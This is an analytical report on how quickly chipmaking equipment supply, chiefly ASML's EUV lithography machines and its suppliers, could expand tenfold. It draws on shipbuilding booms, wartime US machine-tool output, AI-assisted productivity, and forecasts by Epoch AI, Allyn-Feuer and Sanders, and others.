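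The researchers fed American manufacturing output from 1960 to 1992 into the model and compared the results with actual machine-tool orders and sales. They judged that the model got the size and timing of the swings roughly right. The model leaves out cancellations and assumes the supplier always has enough equipment, so it tests only how far labour can hold back output.

The training time, which the researchers took from their field interviews, is open to dispute. Bihler, a machine builder they visited, considered operators fully competent only after five years. Its customers expected people to learn in weeks or months and blamed Bihler for making its machines needlessly hard to use. ASML's assembly work may be easier to divide into tasks that newcomers can learn quickly, but mirror polishing may not be.

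The size of an expansion matters because trained people have to teach the newcomers. Suppose a workshop has 100 trained people, each newcomer does half a trained person's work, and teaching one takes a tenth of a trained person's time (an invented figure). Each newcomer then adds 0.4 of a trained person's output, so the workshop has to hire 75 people to raise output by 30% and 250 to double it. With 1,000 newcomers, all 100 trained people are teaching full time, and the workshop produces five times its original output. It can't reach ten times that original output until some of the newcomers have learned the job, however much money it has.

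### What happened in shipbuilding

Ships, like chipmaking machines, are expensive, last for decades, take years to arrive and are ordered in waves. Kalouptsidi (2014), in *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping*, studied ships that carry cargo such as grain, coal and ore. Shipyards take longer to deliver when investment is high, and she modeled shipowners' decisions to measure the effect. She used the prices of second-hand ships to estimate what a ship is worth to its owner.

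She then compared the real market with one where construction always takes the same time, and with one where ships arrive immediately. Each step lowered ship prices and made investment larger and more volatile. Longer waits in a boom therefore hold investment back, because some owners decide that a ship arriving in three or four years will miss the boom and don't order it. This effect works against the lead time syndrome, in which a longer wait brings in more orders.

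Shipbrokers have seen long waits both encourage and discourage orders. Baltic Exchange's *Baltic Investor Index Quarterly* (2023) put the wait for a new ship at more than three years, the longest since 2010, and said that investors who expected costs and lead times to rise had some reason to order now. IFCHOR GALBRAITHS's *Average lead time for new bulk carrier orders have risen* (2025) reported that the wait for a bulk carrier passed two and a half years in April 2025, a seven-year high. The broker said the wait was one of the things deterring buyers. Shipyards were also giving slots to container ships, which earn them more.

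The shipping boom of the 2000s is a closer parallel to a sudden expansion. The shipping economist Stopford (2008) recalled that in 2003 ships on order equalled 15% of the existing fleet and shipyards had no plans to expand. By the start of 2008 the share was 44%. UNCTAD's *Structure, Ownership and Registration of the World Fleet* reported orders for 495 million deadweight tons, a measure of carrying capacity, against a fleet of 1.12 billion.

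The consultancy Drewry estimated that shipyards delivered 79 million deadweight tons in 2008, according to bulk-online's *Shipbuilding*. At that pace, the orders outstanding at the start of the year would have taken more than six years to fill. Many ships were late, and the article warned that judging shipyards' capacity by their order books led to overestimates. It also forecast that perhaps 10% to 15% of the remaining orders would be cancelled.

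Yet shipyards did expand. The world fleet almost doubled between 2003 and 2013, according to the shipping analyst Scott. Lithography probably couldn't expand as quickly, because many shipyards can build a bulk carrier but only ASML can build an EUV machine. By late 2023, the number of active shipyards had fallen to about 150, the fewest since 2005, just as waits reached their longest in thirteen years.

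Competition also limits how long a queue can last. Anderson and colleagues describe how American machine-tool builders kept large backlogs so they would have work during slumps. In the 1970s and 1980s, foreign rivals took customers from them, partly by delivering faster. ASML's EUV customers can't switch suppliers in this way because no other company sells EUV machines.

### Multiply, add or merely grow

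The wait grows by years when the tiers of the supply chain expand one after another instead of together. Suppose customers order ten years' worth of machines at once, and output stays flat until all three tiers have expanded, then triples. If the tiers start together and finish in four years, the last machine arrives after six years. If they expand one after another and finish in nine, it arrives after 9.3 years, only slightly sooner than the ten years it would take without any expansion.

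Duplicate orders increase a toolmaker's backlog and the wait it quotes, but not the time it needs to build the machines customers will actually pay for. Waits also rise steeply as a supplier nears full capacity, most severely at small suppliers. This effect explains how a shortage begins better than how long it lasts once orders far exceed output.

The wait for EUV machines is very unlikely to increase more than tenfold. The backlog at the end of 2025 already covered 26 months, so a tenfold increase would mean a wait of more than 21 years. Even if ASML never expanded, orders would have to run at ten times its output for over two years to create that backlog. If output grew by 30% a year, one year of orders at ten times output would roughly double or triple the wait.

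The claim is more plausible for machines that normally arrive within six months, such as many etching and deposition machines. A year of tenfold orders could multiply that wait by nine even with 30% growth in output, and by more if suppliers hesitated to expand. That delay would still be shorter than the delay for lithography, so a new fab would probably be waiting for its EUV machines anyway.

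## What could shorten the wait

Once orders far exceed output, the wait depends mainly on how fast output grows. If a toolmaker's backlog equals ten years of current output, a new customer waits 4.9 years when output grows by 30% a year, and 3.7 years when it grows by 60%. The wait also falls if fabs need fewer new machines.

### More machines from the same buildings

In July 2026, ASML was moving prototypes and research machines out of some of its cleanroom bays so that it could use every bay to build machines for customers, Dassen told investors, according to StatementDog's transcript of the call. The company is also cutting each EUV machine's time in the cleanroom from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16, partly by testing less. Dassen told reporters that customers were "open to that", according to TNW.

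The faster build saves a buyer at the front of the queue only six or seven weeks, but buyers further back can gain more because every machine ahead of them leaves sooner. A bay that finished 2.4 machines a year at the old pace could finish about 3.3 to 3.5, or roughly 40% more. If parts also arrived 40% faster, a 21-month queue would shrink to 15 months.

With measures like these and no new buildings, ASML plans to increase EUV and immersion capacity by 30% in 2027 and is studying another 30% increase for 2028. Evertiq reports that these increases would still fall short of demand.

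Wafer capacity should rise faster than the number of machines. ASML will have almost stopped shipping an older, slower EUV model by 2027, so Dassen expected that year's shipments to add about 45% more EUV capacity than the 2026 shipments did, with 30% more machines.

ASML's output rose quickly during 2026. It sold 67 new lithography machines of all kinds in the first quarter, 86 in the second and 113 in the third. Part of that rise was a recovery from a misjudgement in 2025, when ASML asked Zeiss to prepare for far fewer immersion machines than customers turned out to want. This held down sales in the first half of 2026, but ASML expected to catch up in the second half and ship about 130 immersion machines for the year, the same as in 2025. It is encouraging that returning to a recent level of output took less than a year, but this is little guide to how long it takes to go far beyond that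 level.

ASML can clear research machines out of a bay only once, and at some point cutting tests further would mean more faulty machines. Dassen also said the plan draws on investments that suppliers had already made in the parts that take longest to produce. Some of the capacity they added after earlier booms has evidently been useful, but ASML is now using it up. Further growth will depend more on slow construction projects, including Zeiss's expansion. The planned rise from 65 low-NA machines in 2026 to about 110 in 2028, or 69% in two years, is a reasonable estimate of what the existing buildings can contribute.

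### More wafers from installed machines

Chipmakers can also speed up the machines they already own. ASML sells upgrades for every version of its EUV and immersion machines. According to ASML, many of these upgrades are mostly software, so a fab gets the extra speed almost at once and loses little production time. Upgrades are especially useful to a chipmaker whose fab has no room for another machine.

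Demand for upgrades has repeatedly exceeded ASML's forecasts. In July, the company expected its income from service and upgrades to grow by more than 30% in 2026. By October it expected about 50%, Dassen said in a results interview (*ASML Holding NV*, 2026). That would bring the year's total to about €12 billion. The total includes routine servicing, which grows with the number of machines in use, so it doesn't show how many extra wafers customers got from upgrades.

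If upgrades made all of the roughly 275 installed EUV machines 10% faster (a hypothetical figure), the gain would equal 27 or 28 additional machines, about five months of ASML's 2026 output, and would require no new mirrors. Upgrades are probably the best remedy available to a chipmaker that needs a little more capacity soon.

Speeding up installed lithography machines would contribute very little to a tenfold expansion. Making every one of them 30% faster would add the equivalent of about 80 machines, while expanding the stock tenfold takes 2,475 more. The rest of the production line also has to keep up. If a fab's etching machines are already at full capacity, wafers will wait there instead of at lithography.

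### Doing without EUV machines

For some chips, chipmakers could go back to printing the finest layers in several passes on immersion DUV machines. Export controls bar Chinese chipmakers from buying EUV machines, but they can make relatively advanced chips with the DUV machines they are allowed to buy (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026, *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*).

Replacing EUV passes with immersion DUV passes would require many more immersion machines. A wafer on TSMC's 3-nanometre process goes through EUV machines about 20 times and DUV machines about 50 times. If three immersion passes replaced each EUV pass (an assumed figure, since the number varies by layer), the wafer would need about 110 DUV passes, more than twice as many. ASML's output of immersion machines was flat in 2026. Even the planned growth to about 220 a year in 2028 would leave few to spare, because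 new fabs also need immersion machines for their ordinary layers.

Fouquet told investors that replacing several passes with a single EUV exposure shifts work from other machines to lithography. Going back to several passes would reverse that shift, so a chipmaker would also need more etching and deposition machines, whose lead times had reached about twelve months by August 2026. That is still shorter than the wait for an EUV machine, so using several passes could make sense for a fab with no EUV slot. But the passes must line up precisely, and each added step increases the risk of spoiling the wafer. The method is most plausible for older processes such as 7-nanometre, where chipmakers have used it in volume.

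Memory makers, however, are replacing multiple immersion passes with single EUV exposures to cut costs, which adds to demand for EUV machines.

High-NA machines could print the finest layers in fewer passes. In the October interview, Fouquet said that Intel was already running them in volume production and that Samsung planned to start in 2028, with TSMC following around 2030. But ASML expected to recognise sales of only four or five in 2026, and their much larger optics also come from Zeiss. High-NA machines are therefore unlikely to relieve a shortage of low-NA machines this decade.

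### Other toolmakers

Buyers have more choice outside lithography. The Chinese toolmakers AMEC and Piotech quoted waits for etching and deposition machines that were two or three months shorter than typical. They can also shorten the wait for chipmakers that never buy from them, by taking orders that would otherwise go to foreign toolmakers.

The possible gain from Chinese toolmakers is modest for now. China accounted for 36.5% of world equipment sales in 2025, and domestic suppliers met about 23% of its demand, or roughly 8% of the world market, according to TrendForce. If Chinese toolmakers doubled their share at home, foreign toolmakers could offer about another 8% of the world's equipment to other buyers. The benefit would be largest for simpler machines and would not extend to EUV.

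Tighter export controls would free some machines for other customers. ASML expected about 20% of its 2026 sales to go to China. When American legislators proposed further restrictions, Dassen said other customers could absorb some of that demand, according to a news report on SemiWiki. Those customers would get DUV machines sooner because Chinese chipmakers would get fewer, and total output would not rise.

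### Money and binding orders

A buyer can shorten its wait by paying for a better place in the queue, which delays other buyers, or by paying for capacity that suppliers would not otherwise have built.

Customers' commitments seem to have influenced ASML's plans in 2026. Morningstar's analysts wrote that customers had begun to back their orders with down payments, which gave ASML the confidence to expand. The chipmakers could commit partly because they had long-term agreements with their own customers. But Dassen said "we're not waiting until we get the orders", and that ASML was preparing for 110 low-NA machines in 2028 although signed orders came nowhere near guaranteeing that number. ASML can bear that risk more easily than a small parts maker can.

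Guarantees to parts makers might therefore achieve more than further payments to ASML, and they could be cheap. In the invented example of a €100 million plant, promising the supplier €35 million if demand faded was enough to make it build at once. ASML's 2022 plan to reach 90 EUV and 600 DUV machines a year was expected to cost the company and its suppliers about €4.5 billion. At the same ratio, guaranteeing the whole plan would have put about €1.6 billion at risk, the price of six or seven EUV machines. This is a guess based on an invented example, and a much larger expansion would cost more, but even a guarantee ten times as large would be less than half of what Patel says one gigawatt of data centre capacity costs.

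With a guarantee, suppliers no longer hesitate to build, but construction takes just as long. In the earlier example with three tiers of suppliers, a guarantee could save up to five years if each tier had been waiting for the next, but it would save no time if all three had already started building.

### Terafab's place in the queue

Terafab, a new chip venture in Texas by Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX, wants a large number of machines. In July, Dassen told reporters that ASML's expansion took Terafab's needs into account. A week later, Musk confirmed that Tesla had ordered equipment for a development fab in Austin (Chen, 2026, *Tesla confirms equipment orders for TeraFab, targets in-house chip production*). By October, he was saying that ASML and other critical suppliers would speed up their shipments (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment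 suppliers will expedite*).

That is the buyer's account, and it doesn't establish whether Terafab paid extra. The delivery dates suggest some success. According to reports from December, at least one EUV machine had been due at the end of 2026. ASML's order book was so full by July that a newcomer with such an early date had probably reserved it well in advance, taken over another customer's slot or been given priority.

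The machine will now arrive in early 2027, and the reports differ on the reason. *400亿美元大单！马斯克旗下Terafab考虑向ASML采购光刻机* (张, 2026) treats the change as a delay in ASML's deliveries, while *Terafab进度延迟也不放缓脚步 据悉将向阿斯麦订购400亿美元设备* (东方财富网 [Eastmoney], 2026) attributes it to delays at Terafab. An earlier Tom's Hardware report, *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027*, gave a later date and said the machine could sit idle until the fab was finished. If it did, moving Terafab up the queue would temporarily reduce the world's chip output, since another chipmaker could have used the machine at once.

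Terafab's longer-term request is far larger. It told ASML it might need up to 100 EUV machines by 2030, according to a report by The Information that 张 cites. ASML's forecasts included hardly any of this demand. The July statement may have referred only to the first few machines.

A hundred machines would be between a fifth and a quarter of ASML's output from 2027 to 2030, depending on whether production levels off at 110 a year or keeps growing by 30%. The reported value of $40 billion assumes each machine costs $400 million, the price of a high-NA machine. At the price SK hynix paid for its EUV machines in 2026, the total would be about $26 billion. Either sum exceeds the $16.8 billion that 张 says Terafab has set aside for its Texas campus.

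Terafab's statement that it may need 100 machines doesn't commit it to buying any, so a parts maker would be unwise to build a plant because of it. If Terafab signed firm orders with large down payments, ASML would have much better grounds for asking its suppliers to expand. Without such orders, a request on this scale would mostly determine which chipmakers get the machines ASML already plans to build.

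### American machine tools, 1939 to 1943

The fastest well-documented expansion of a toolmaking industry took place in the United States around the Second World War. Factories for aircraft, engines and guns needed huge numbers of lathes, milling machines and other machine tools. Official wartime statistics give roughly these values for yearly shipments:

| Year | Shipments ($ million, approximate) | Multiple of 1939 |
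|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 200 | 1 |
| 1940 | 440 | 2.2 |
| 1941 | 775 | 3.9 |
| 1942 | 1,320 | 6.6 |
| 1943 | 1,180 | 5.9 |

The value of output rose 6.6-fold in three years, or about 88% a year. Higher prices and costlier machines account for some of the increase, so the number of machines rose less. At 88% annual growth, a queue equal to ten years of output at the 1939 pace would have taken about 3.2 years to clear, roughly two-thirds as long as at 30% growth.

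Machine-tool builders had good reason to hesitate, because they had seen orders collapse after the First World War and again in the Depression. The government took over much of the risk. From about 1941, a federal agency called the Defense Plant Corporation placed "pool orders" for standard machines before any war contractor had asked for them, typically paying about 30% in advance. If a contractor later ordered one of the machines, its order replaced the government's. If none did, the government had to take the machine. Tax rules also let companies write off approved war plants over five years, much faster than usual.

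Pool orders explain only part of the growth in shipments. Shipments had already more than doubled in 1940, when Britain and France were placing large numbers of orders. Builders added shifts and passed work to firms that normally made other machinery. The government later stopped the production of civilian cars, which freed factories and workers for war production.

Officials also used priority ratings to decide which orders builders had to fill first. The ratings could direct machines to more urgent factories, but they did not increase the number built. They became much less effective when too many orders carried the top rating, and in 1942 officials began reserving fixed shares of output for the armed services and other users.

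The builders were right to worry. Monthly shipments peaked at the end of 1942, and by 1944 yearly output was less than half its peak. After the war, surplus machines from government plants competed with new ones. A builder that had paid for its own expansion, expecting the boom to last, could easily have gone bankrupt.

Machine tools are a weak comparison for EUV machines. A few hundred firms built machine tools, and many more could make parts or learn to build the simpler models. The industry could also use its own products to expand, since a lathe can make parts for another lathe. Millions of Americans were unemployed in 1939, so there were workers to hire. ASML, by contrast, has one optics supplier, which does some work that no other company could quickly take over.

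The wartime record casts doubt on whether long training times are a fixed limit. In the model by Anderson and colleagues, machine-tool workers normally need five years to learn the job. Wartime builders grew too fast for every newcomer to have needed that long to become useful. They split skilled jobs into simpler ones. ASML may be able to do the same in assembly more easily than Zeiss can in polishing.

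If ASML somehow matched the wartime rise, it would make about 430 low-NA machines in 2029. If it then kept production at that level, the stock of EUV machines would reach ten times its early-2026 size in late 2033, compared with 2035 under steady growth of 30% a year. The wartime pace is a more plausible upper limit for etching and deposition machines, which several companies make, than for EUV machines.

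### AI and robots

AI could help toolmakers design parts and factories faster, schedule scarce bays and polishing machines, find the causes of failed tests and teach new staff. Capable robots could eventually take on assembly.

The largest gain may be in training. In the earlier invented example, a workshop with 100 trained people could not at first raise output beyond five times its original level, because by then all of them were teaching. If AI did all the teaching, the workshop could pass that limit. It could hire 1,800 newcomers, each half as productive as a trained person, and reach ten times its original output. Robots that could do the work would help even more, since a company can copy a skill from one robot to another. The workshop would still need ten times the space, machinery and materials to produce ten times as much.

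Speeding up one stage often does little for the total. The independent researcher Zihao Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, gives an example from chip design. If AI makes a stage that takes 20% of the time 20 times faster, the whole job becomes only 1.235 times as fast:

1 / (0.8 + 0.2 / 20) ≈ 1.235

Even if the stage took no time at all, the whole process would be only 1.25 times faster. The EUV machine is similar, because its 22 weeks in the cleanroom are about a fifth of a 26-month wait. If robots did the cleanroom work 20 times faster and nothing else changed, the wait would still be about 21 months. The gain would be much larger if cleanroom space were causing the queue, but parts seem to be the tighter limit.

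Wang also sketches scenarios for 2027 to 2031 in which making a chip, as opposed to designing it, becomes 0% to 10% faster. He calls these speedups hypothetical inputs. They apply to making chips, so they are at best an analogy for building chipmaking machines.

Gains on single tasks can be much larger than gains across a whole factory. Nvidia, TSMC and the design-software company Synopsys reported that some calculations for making masks had become 40 to 60 times faster. An industry analysis from 2026 found that AI raised the throughput of fab equipment by about 3% to 5% in selected uses. If every installed EUV machine improved by that much, the added capacity would equal that of eight to fourteen extra machines.

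Even with humanoid robots and AI that could do all digital office work at ten times human speed, chip production might grow only 20% to 30% faster over the next two or three years. This is a guess by an engineer who develops AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States. For advanced chips, a speedup of that size would raise yearly growth from 14% to between 16.8% and 18.2%.

The argument rests on the time that physical steps take. Concrete takes weeks to harden, and engineers have to run real wafers for months to find out why chips fail. Toolmakers also depend on specialised suppliers that need time to expand. On this view, robots would add little inside a fab because machines already move and process the wafers, and people mainly do repairs.

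| Claim | Figure | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Whole job, if a fifth of it becomes 20 times faster | 1.235 times as fast | Wang's arithmetic, with an assumed share |
| Making chips, 2027–2031 | 1.00–1.10 times as fast | Wang's hypothetical scenarios |
| Some mask calculations | 40–60 times faster | Company reports, via Wang |
| Fab equipment in selected uses | 3–5% more throughput | Industry analysis, via Wang |
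| Growth of chip production with very strong AI | 20–30% faster | The Samsung engineer's guess |

The engineer's starting point already looks too low. ASML's planned shipments for 2026 would increase the number of EUV machines by about 24% in one year, though wafer output will grow less because newer chips need more EUV layers. The engineer's reasoning is also stronger for two or three years than for ten, because over a decade AI could help design polishing methods that need fewer rounds of correction, and robots could help build the additional factories.

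The engineer said it would be evidence against the guess if ASML raised its output from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML currently plans to reach about 110 a year.

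## Estimates of how delay grows with scale

Several forecasters have quantified the idea that larger expansions take longer. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the lead time. Others have listed waits for orders of different sizes, estimated the odds of making enough wafers by a certain date, or calculated the extra cost of growing faster. Each of these estimates has implications for how long it would take to expand today's advanced wafer capacity tenfold.

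### One extra year per tenfold increase

Epoch AI measures lead time from the planning of an AI model until the model is in use, so it includes far more than the wait for a machine. For a fab, lead time starts when investors can credibly promise the money and ends somewhere between the first chips and full production.

Epoch AI argues that a growing company has to take on new kinds of project. It can rent GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, while it is small, but later it buys them and then needs new data centres, power plants and eventually chip factories.

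| Main constraint | Company's investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

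The lead time rises by about four and a half years between $30 million and $300 billion, a span of four tenfold increases, or about 1.1 years per tenfold increase. A straight line fitted to all six rows, using the midpoint of each range, gives 1.0 years.

The fit depends heavily on the new fab. Without that row, each tenfold increase adds only about nine months. Epoch AI also gives inconsistent figures for the increase. For most of the article it gives about a year, but near the end it says the increase could plausibly be four months "instead of 8 months", without explaining where the eight comes from.

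A bigger problem is that the rows describe different kinds of project rather than one kind at several sizes. They show that building a fab takes longer than renting a GPU, but they don't show whether building ten fabs takes longer than building one. If ten chipmakers start identical fabs on the same day and nothing they need is scarce, all ten open at the same time. Building ten takes longer than building one only if the chipmakers compete for machines, builders or staff.

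Epoch AI's table mostly leaves out this competition. Its two-year estimate for upgrading a fab is made up of 12 to 18 months for ASML to deliver the equipment, plus time to install it and reach good production. The delivery time is a fixed input, so the rule can't be used to estimate how much a surge of orders would lengthen it.

Size is also a poor guide to how long a data centre takes to build. Epoch AI reports that xAI built Colossus, which draws about 300 megawatts, in 122 days. The developer Crusoe planned to expand its Abilene campus to 1.2 gigawatts within two years of starting construction. Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, isn't much larger than Abilene but was due to take four to five years, at least twice as long.

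A company can sometimes avoid the wait for construction by renting capacity, but the industry as a whole still has to build that capacity first. In the table, buying replaces renting at $30 million, but by July 2026 Anthropic was leasing capacity at Colossus for $1.25 billion a month, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026).

### How a trillion-dollar cluster slips to 2035

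Epoch AI applied its rule to OpenAI, which it estimated had about $15 billion of computing equipment in mid-2025. If that grew 2.2 times a year, it would reach $1 trillion in about 5.3 years, or late 2030. This is a 67-fold increase, or about 1.8 tenfold increases. Simply adding one year for each tenfold increase would delay the trillion-dollar cluster to 2032, but Epoch AI's date is around 2035.

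The difference arises because Epoch AI lets the delays accumulate. It expects investors to raise spending in steps, checking the returns from each before paying for the next, so a delay in one step pushes back all the later ones.

Epoch AI describes the calculation only briefly, but a simple version gives nearly the same date. Suppose the company grows in steps of 2.2 times, and the first step takes the usual year. On a logarithmic scale, each step is about a third of a tenfold increase, so each takes 4.1 months longer than the one before.

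| Date on the original trend | Computing stock ($ billion) | Extra time for this step (months) | Total delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Mid-2027 | 73 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Mid-2028 | 160 | 8.2 | 12.3 |
| Mid-2029 | 351 | 12.3 | 24.6 |
| Mid-2030 | 773 | 16.4 | 41.0 |
| Late 2030 | 1,000 | 6.7 (part of a step) | 47.7 |

The total delay is four years, which puts the trillion-dollar cluster in late 2034. If each tenfold increase added eight months, the date would be mid-2033, and if each added four months, it would be early 2032.

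The total delay depends as much on the number of steps as on the length of each delay. Epoch AI also suggests that investors might raise spending tenfold at a time. Spending would then reach a trillion dollars in only two steps, and because the second would take a year longer than the first, the total delay would be about one year. If a company ordered equipment for the next step before finishing the last one, the delays would overlap instead of adding up.

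Epoch AI says the slowdown might also be smaller because investors may find ways to judge returns before a model is in use, companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and a government could pay for a crash programme. However, the table omits the time needed to train workers, which could make the slowdown larger. Epoch AI also says the rule applies to a company's whole stock of computing equipment, so a company can keep enlarging its biggest training run for another year or two by giving it a larger share of that stock.

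*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much slower growth in computing power could delay AI progress. It measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they take people. Using OpenAI's projection of its own computing power, it finds that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than the past trend suggests. The model assumes that better software alone cannot cause runaway progress, so it may overstate how much depends on hardware.

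### The 2023 forecast

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made a similar list two years before Epoch AI did, when they argued that AI was very unlikely to do nearly all human work by 2043. They call the figures illustrative.

| GPUs ordered | Wait | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 | Seconds | A data centre assigns GPUs it already has |
| About 1,000 | Weeks to months | A cloud company orders and installs more |
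| About 100,000 | Months to years | Nvidia orders more capacity from TSMC |
| About 10 million | 3–5 years | TSMC builds fabs and toolmakers equip them |
| About 1 billion | Years, with no number given | The world trains engineers and builds power plants, fabs and the tools to make more tools |

If 1,000 GPUs take two months and 10 million take four years, each tenfold increase adds just under a year. This almost exactly matches Epoch AI's rule, but the match adds little support for the rule because both estimates rely on the time it takes to build a fab.

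For the largest order, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders rely on their claim about chains of tools needed to build other tools. They write that expanding the industry several times over could take more than a decade, but they don't say how long such a chain would take. In the earlier example, three tiers of suppliers waited for one another and the expansion still took only nine years, so a chain of tools would have to be longer or slower to support a forecast of more than ten.

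The forecast also gives a probability of making enough wafers for AI. Because AI's demand for wafers was uncertain, it treats seven possible levels as equally likely and uses a guessed probability of meeting each. It assumes that wafers last five years and that Nvidia was using about 20,000 a year in early 2023.

| Wafers needed a year | Yearly growth needed for 15 years | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
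| Under 20,000 | None | 99% |
| 20,000 | None | 99% |
| 200,000 | 17% | 90% |
| 2 million | 36% | 50% |
| 20 million | 58% | 10% |
| 200 million | 85% | 5% |
| More than 200 million | Over 85% | 2% |

The average is 51%. Their 46% for this step of the forecast also includes the chance of building enough power plants.

The use of wafers for AI has grown much faster than the middle of this table required. Two rough figures from the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, 150,000 wafers a month on TSMC's 3-nanometre process and a 70% share for Nvidia in 2027, imply that Nvidia will use almost 1.3 million of those wafers that year, more than 60 times the 2023 figure. At 36% growth a year, that increase would have taken more than thirteen years. The comparison somewhat overstates the growth in AI use, because not all of those wafers become AI chips.

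ASML's output grew more slowly than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. They thought it would make about 60 EUV machines in 2023, but it sold only 42 low-NA machines in 2024 and 44 in 2025. AI could still grow quickly because chipmakers moved wafers from other products. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated this, estimating that reallocation alone could in theory increase Nvidia's production about a hundredfold. Most of the growth from reallocation has now happened, so the early rise is weak evidence of how fast the industry can add machines.

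Their table makes the next stage look harder than it is, because the 58% growth for 20 million wafers starts from Nvidia's tiny share in 2023. All companies together made roughly 2 million leading-edge wafers in 2022, and reaching 20 million from there takes only 17% growth a year for fifteen years. The stock of EUV machines, which they put at 150 in late 2022, grew by about 20% a year from then until early 2026. If AI needed all 20 million wafers, none would be left for anything else, but 10% now looks too low for a world with very high demand for the chips.

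One of their checks on these figures also appears to contain an error. They estimate that an EUV machine can handle 60,000 advanced wafers a year, and that half of the world's 150 machines could therefore make about 2 million. At 60,000 each, 75 machines could make 4.5 million, so the check matches their estimate of world production less closely than they say.

Even large corrections change the overall odds only moderately. Raising the chance for 2 million wafers from 50% to 95%, and for 20 million from 10% to 50%, would lift the average from 51% to 63%. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the possibility that AI needs hundreds of millions of wafers a year.

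### Paying more to grow faster

In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, companies can add computing equipment at any speed, but each unit costs more the faster they add it. The paper explains this extra cost by citing the difficulty of building fabs and expanding the supply of specialised equipment.

In a simplified form of the model's formula, the cost of each unit is its ordinary price multiplied by:

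[(1 + *a* × *r*)ⁿ − 1] / (*n* × *a* × *r*)

Here *r* is the amount of new computing equipment added in a year, as a share of the existing stock. The timescale *a*, in years, and the exponent *n* determine how quickly costs rise. The paper considers exponents above 2. The example below uses *n* = 4 and *a* = 2 years.

| New equipment a year, as a share of the stock | Cost per unit, compared with the ordinary price | Yearly bill, compared with the ordinary price of the whole stock |
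|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.75 times | 1.9 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 10 times |
| 200% | 39 times | 78 times |

Doubling yearly additions of computing equipment from 50% to 100% of the existing stock raises the yearly cost more than fivefold. Under GATE's assumption that 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, additions of 50% increase the stock by about 20%.

Under a fixed two-year delay, every buyer waits two years, however rich. With GATE's rising cost, a rich enough buyer could get the equipment at once, and a poorer one would buy less each year without joining a queue. GATE's cost per unit also depends only on how fast the stock grows, so expanding tenfold from a large base costs no more per unit than expanding tenfold from a small one at the same pace. Under Epoch AI's rule, by contrast, each further tenfold increase takes longer.

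Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE does not explicitly model steps that have to happen one after another, and it doubts the model's prediction that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI today.

The same formula can be used to roughly estimate the cost of speeding up deliveries of EUV machines, though GATE wasn't designed for this. ASML's planned output for 2026 is about 24% of the early-2026 stock. If machines don't wear out, each machine would cost 1.7 times as much as at that pace if the stock grew tenfold in five years, and 3.3 times as much if it did so in three. In the three-year case, an average machine would cost about €800 million instead of €240 million.

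With an exponent of 2, the three-year expansion would cost only 43% more per machine. So the result depends mostly on the exponent, which nobody has measured for a tenfold expansion. The calculation also assumes that Zeiss could make mirrors on any schedule if paid enough, and there is good reason to doubt that given its factories.

### Estimates from 2026

TSMC processed 3.3 million wafers in the first quarter of 2025 and about 4.3 million a year later, an increase of 30%, according to All About Industries. Some of the increase came from using existing plants more fully, which TSMC can't repeat indefinitely. The totals also include older kinds of chip.

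Memory makers expect to grow more slowly. Chey Tae-won, chairman of the group that owns SK hynix, said in 2026 that capacity would double in five years and that the memory shortage would last until 2030. Doubling in five years means growth of about 15% a year, close to the 14% that SEMI projects for advanced chips. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by the Samsung engineer, uses SEMI's projection as a baseline. It also cites Epoch AI's one-year rule as a reason to expect little acceleration, so its forecast isn't independent support for the rule.

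The research firm Bernstein estimated that a much larger expansion, enough to make a terawatt of AI chips a year, could cost $5 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab semiconductor project could cost $5 trillion*. That output is Musk's long-term goal. Bernstein called the calculation very rough. It comes to $5 billion per gigawatt, about four times what Patel estimated for the EUV machines alone, which is plausible because a fab needs a great deal of other equipment.

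At Patel's 3.5 machines per gigawatt, the 2,475 additional EUV machines needed to increase the stock tenfold could print about 700 gigawatts of AI chips a year. On Bernstein's figure, the expansion would cost about $3.5 trillion. Capital Regime Intelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence* reports that SEMI expects sales of chipmaking equipment to reach about $166 billion in 2026. The cost of the expansion would equal 21 years of sales at that level. If sales kept growing by 23% a year, the expansion would take about eight years with all the equipment going towards it, or eleven with half.

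The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes limits on chip production as significant but unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030, if investment continues. By 2030, those rates would produce models trained with 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and the report considers 100,000 times possible. One reason it gives is that the biggest AI companies can take a larger share of the available chips. A few models can therefore grow quickly even if total chipmaking capacity grows slowly.

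### Years to ten times today's advanced wafers

The table below converts these estimates into dates for a tenfold expansion. Most of the conversions need an extra assumption, usually that a recent or projected growth rate continues for many years.

| Estimate | Assumption | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chipmakers commit at once, and the expansion takes one year longer than a new fab | 5–6 years | About 2032 |
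| Bernstein's cost with SEMI's sales | Equipment sales grow by 23% a year | 8–11 years | 2034–2037 |
| TSMC's recent growth | Output keeps growing by 30% a year | About 9 years | Late 2034 |
| ASML's planned growth | EUV output keeps growing by 30% a year | About 9 years | 2035 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10% chance of ten times 2022 production | Probably over 12 years | Probably after 2038 |
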